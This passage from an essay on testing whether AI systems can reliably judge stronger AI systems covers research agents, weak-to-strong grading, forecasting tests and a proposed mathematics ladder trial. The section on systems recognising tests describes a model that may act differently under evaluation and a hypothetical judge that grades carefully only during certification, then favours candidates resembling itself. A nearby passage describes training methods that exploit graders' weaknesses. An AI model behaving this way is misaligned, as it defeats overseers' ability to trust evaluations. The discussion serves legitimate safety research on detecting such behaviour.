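Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a similar test in machine learning. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

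The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned these after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few signals for detecting when a model's input data had changed. None worked, and it concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". A philosopher would make the same mistake by refuting three theories of justice and concluding that every theory of justice is false.

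The study also has some evidence about AI judges. The agents could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never accepted a draft, and it noticed many of the faults the experts later found. But it gave minor faults about as much weight as serious ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" where the experts thought the paper clearly deserved rejection. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on its verdict.

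Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. A test of judges must also include good work. Two papers are also a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, but developers have released stronger models since.

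Hiding authorship would remove one bias, but ordinary blind review is unreliable too. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Weaker judges

Researchers can imitate the ladder's weak judges by using tasks that experts can check and non-experts can't. For example, second-year students could grade AI-written essays on what Kant argued about lying, and Kant scholars could check the students' verdicts. This would test the premise that a judge can recognise work that is better than its own, which earlier experiments on judges mostly tested with factual questions.

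The result could be too encouraging, because students and scholars share a language, a culture and most of their intuitions. A student may therefore follow a scholar's reasoning much more easily than a scholar could follow a superhuman system's. It is also easier to check what Kant wrote, which is on record, than whether he was right.

Redwood Research would go further and vary the quality of the judges during training. For example, developers could train four copies of a model, each on marks from a different group: professors, doctoral students, second-year students, and second-year students who get two minutes per essay. The professors would then grade essays by all four copies. Scores of 80, 78, 77 and 75 would suggest that a system can become much better than its judges, as Clymer hopes. Scores of 80, 65, 45 and 30 would support Yudkowsky's "garbage in, garbage out".

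Similar scores could also mean that the marks had no effect because the model already had the skill. To check this, developers would need a fifth copy that never saw any marks. If it scored 74, the students' marks would have made almost no difference. The professors can't spot mistakes beyond their own ability either, so even a good result wouldn't show what happens when the professors are the weak judges.

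A related check can reveal whether developers have found a good training method or only one that fools the graders. They choose a method using quick grades, then have better judges grade the same work more carefully. The chosen method's score normally falls somewhat, because luck probably helped it win. A much larger fall suggests that the method exploited the quick graders' weaknesses. But Redwood Research concedes that in philosophy, people can't get a highly accurate answer just by spending much more effort. The careful grade might repeat the quick grader's prejudice.

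### Forecasting without practice

Forecasting requires judgement that is hard to check in advance, but later events show which forecasts were right. Redwood Research suggests taking a system that was never trained directly to make accurate forecasts, giving it huge resources, and asking it to forecast as well as it can. A good system might train a copy of itself on past events, allow for the differences between those events and the new ones, and decide how far to trust the copy.

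The test requires the system to notice what good judgement requires on a kind of task it has never been rewarded for. It is therefore relevant to Shulman's disagreement with Dai about whether methods carry over between fields. If a system reasons well only on tasks it has practised, there is little reason to expect it to reason well about digital minds.

It would be hard to keep forecasting out of a system's training. Training texts are full of forecasts and advice about forecasting, and a company that sells forecasts has an obvious reason to train for them. Once it does, good results show that the system can forecast but are much weaker evidence that it would apply itself to an unfamiliar task. Even without such training, the test shares the weakness of Shulman's plan, since skill at forecasting might not carry over to ethics.

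### An average and a minimum

A certificate could state a judge's average accuracy, but people who rely on a single verdict need to know how bad the judge can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much average and worst-case performance can differ. Its 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants, are easy for most people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

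The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also counted a group of four variants as passed only if a model answered each variant correctly four times. On this stricter measure, the same models averaged 85.8% and the best reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

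These figures don't transfer directly to judges of philosophy. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On questions without images, the top nine models passed between 83% and 97% of the groups. A single person got only about 91% of the original questions right. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the researchers had changed, and so solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This kind of mistake is familiar from the argument about Aunt Dahlia.

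The pattern of mistakes also matters for a certificate. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and it got at least one of four tries right only 97.9% of the time. Asking such a judge the same question again hardly helps, so examiners need to change the question. But they can't just list the topics to avoid, because a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

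Showing that a judge meets a high minimum accuracy also takes many tests. A reliable ten-tier ladder requires 99.5% accuracy, and a judge would need about 600 correct verdicts in a row to demonstrate that with 95% confidence, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Each verdict would have to be on a whole AI system whose quality the examiners already knew. Developers would almost certainly test the judge on single essays instead, and then have to guess how well it judges systems.

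### When systems recognise a test

All these results could mislead if a system behaves differently in tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases. It could have changed its behaviour in those cases, but the figure doesn't show that it did.

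A test can still show how good a system can be when the system recognizes that it is being tested, just as an exam shows that students can do the work even though they know they are taking it. Recognition matters more when the test is meant to predict how a judge will grade once nobody is checking. A system might read every essay carefully during certification and later pass whichever candidate most resembles itself.

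Hiding a test from capable models is getting harder, which is partly why Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an AI judge might recognise an essay that examiners had written to trap it. Redwood Research suggests deceiving a system about the tests, perhaps even building a fake world for it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If its behaviour stays the same, the system may be consistent or may have detected the deception.

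Examiners could also slip essays with known faults into a judge's everyday work, much as airport scanners sometimes show staff a false image of a weapon. A judge that can't tell which essays are tests has to grade all of them carefully. But examiners can plant only the faults they know about.

### A two-tier trial

A small ladder in a field with known answers, such as university mathematics written in ordinary prose, could help answer several of these questions at once. Organisers could take statements that a computer has already proved or disproved and ask AI systems to argue for or against them. First-year students, who can't reliably find flaws in the arguments, would play the part of the human philosophers.

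1. Students grade the arguments of several AI systems without seeing the answers. Developers train the systems on these marks, and the students certify the best one as tier one.
2. Developers prepare 40 more capable systems as candidates for tier two. Half of them argue soundly. The other half have learned to win approval with persuasive but faulty arguments.
3. The students, tier one and a group of professional mathematicians separately decide which candidates to pass, again without seeing the answers.
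4. The organisers compare all three sets of verdicts with the answer key.

The systems shouldn't have trained on mathematics with checked answers, because tier one's judgement might then come from that training and not from the students, so developers would probably have to build special models. They would also need a copy of tier one that never saw the students' marks.

Here are some invented results, with two possible outcomes for tier one:

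| Judge | Sound candidates passed (of 20) | Faulty candidates passed (of 20) | Share of passes that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| Tier one, if the ladder works | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Tier one, if the ladder fails | 18 | 13 | 58% |
| Mathematicians | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The result in the second row would be evidence for the ladder if the copy without the students' marks did clearly worse. The students would have certified a judge much better than themselves, and it would have caught most of the candidates that fooled them. If the copy did equally well, the students' grading would have added nothing, just as the intermediate teachers added nothing in Bao and colleagues' chain of mathematics models.

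The result in the third row would count against the ladder, especially if tier one passed the same faulty candidates as the students. Tier one would then have learned what students find convincing. With only 20 faulty candidates, a small improvement, say from 12 wrong passes to 9, could easily be luck. The organisers could repeat the trial with more capable candidates to see how quickly tier one's advantage shrinks.

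So far this tests whether tier one can recognise good mathematicians, but in a longer ladder tier one must also recognise good judges. The organisers should therefore have tier one's successful candidates grade a new batch of systems, and check those verdicts too.

They could also teach the students a mistake and track it up the ladder. Suppose the students learn that proof by contradiction is slightly suspect, and take off 10 marks for it. If tier one takes off 7 marks and tier two takes off 5, each tier passes on about 70% of the error it inherited. In the earlier equation for how errors grow, *r* is then about 0.7, and the first judges' error is shrinking. If the deductions are 10, 11 and 12, *r* is about 1.1 and the error is growing. This test would help settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Clymer, at least for mathematics.

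### From mathematics to philosophy

Even if the ladder worked in mathematics, it might not work in philosophy. The organisers could count the faulty candidates in mathematics because they had an answer key, but in philosophy they could count only the candidates that experts disliked. Someone who trusts the ladder in philosophy because it worked in mathematics is assuming that good judgement carries over from checkable questions to philosophical ones. Shulman's plan relies on the same assumption.

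Mathematics might also correct errors in a way that philosophy doesn't. A system that rejects proof by contradiction will keep encountering theorems that mathematicians have proved that way, and may learn to accept the method, but one that underrates the pain of fish may never encounter such clear evidence against its view. So *r* could be below 1 in the trial because the subject is mathematics, even if the ladder itself corrects very little.

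People would probably learn more if a ladder failed a test on mathematical arguments than if it passed. Flaws in those arguments are definite, and tier one would be judging systems not far above it, so a ladder that failed would be a poor choice for questions about digital minds.

The step would be smaller if the organisers repeated the trial in fields progressively harder to check, such as chemistry, then psychology, where later experiments show which findings hold up. In the successful example, tier one passed nine fewer faulty candidates than the students did. If that advantage fell to six in chemistry and two in psychology, people should expect little or no advantage in philosophy. If it stayed near nine, the case for trying the ladder on philosophical questions would be much stronger.

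Short arguments are also easier to judge than the long projects AI systems would carry out after a handover. Redwood Research thinks developers would have time for a test a fifth as long as the real job. If that job takes five months and the systems work 50 times faster than people, a one-month test would produce about four years' worth of human work, which experts might need years to grade.
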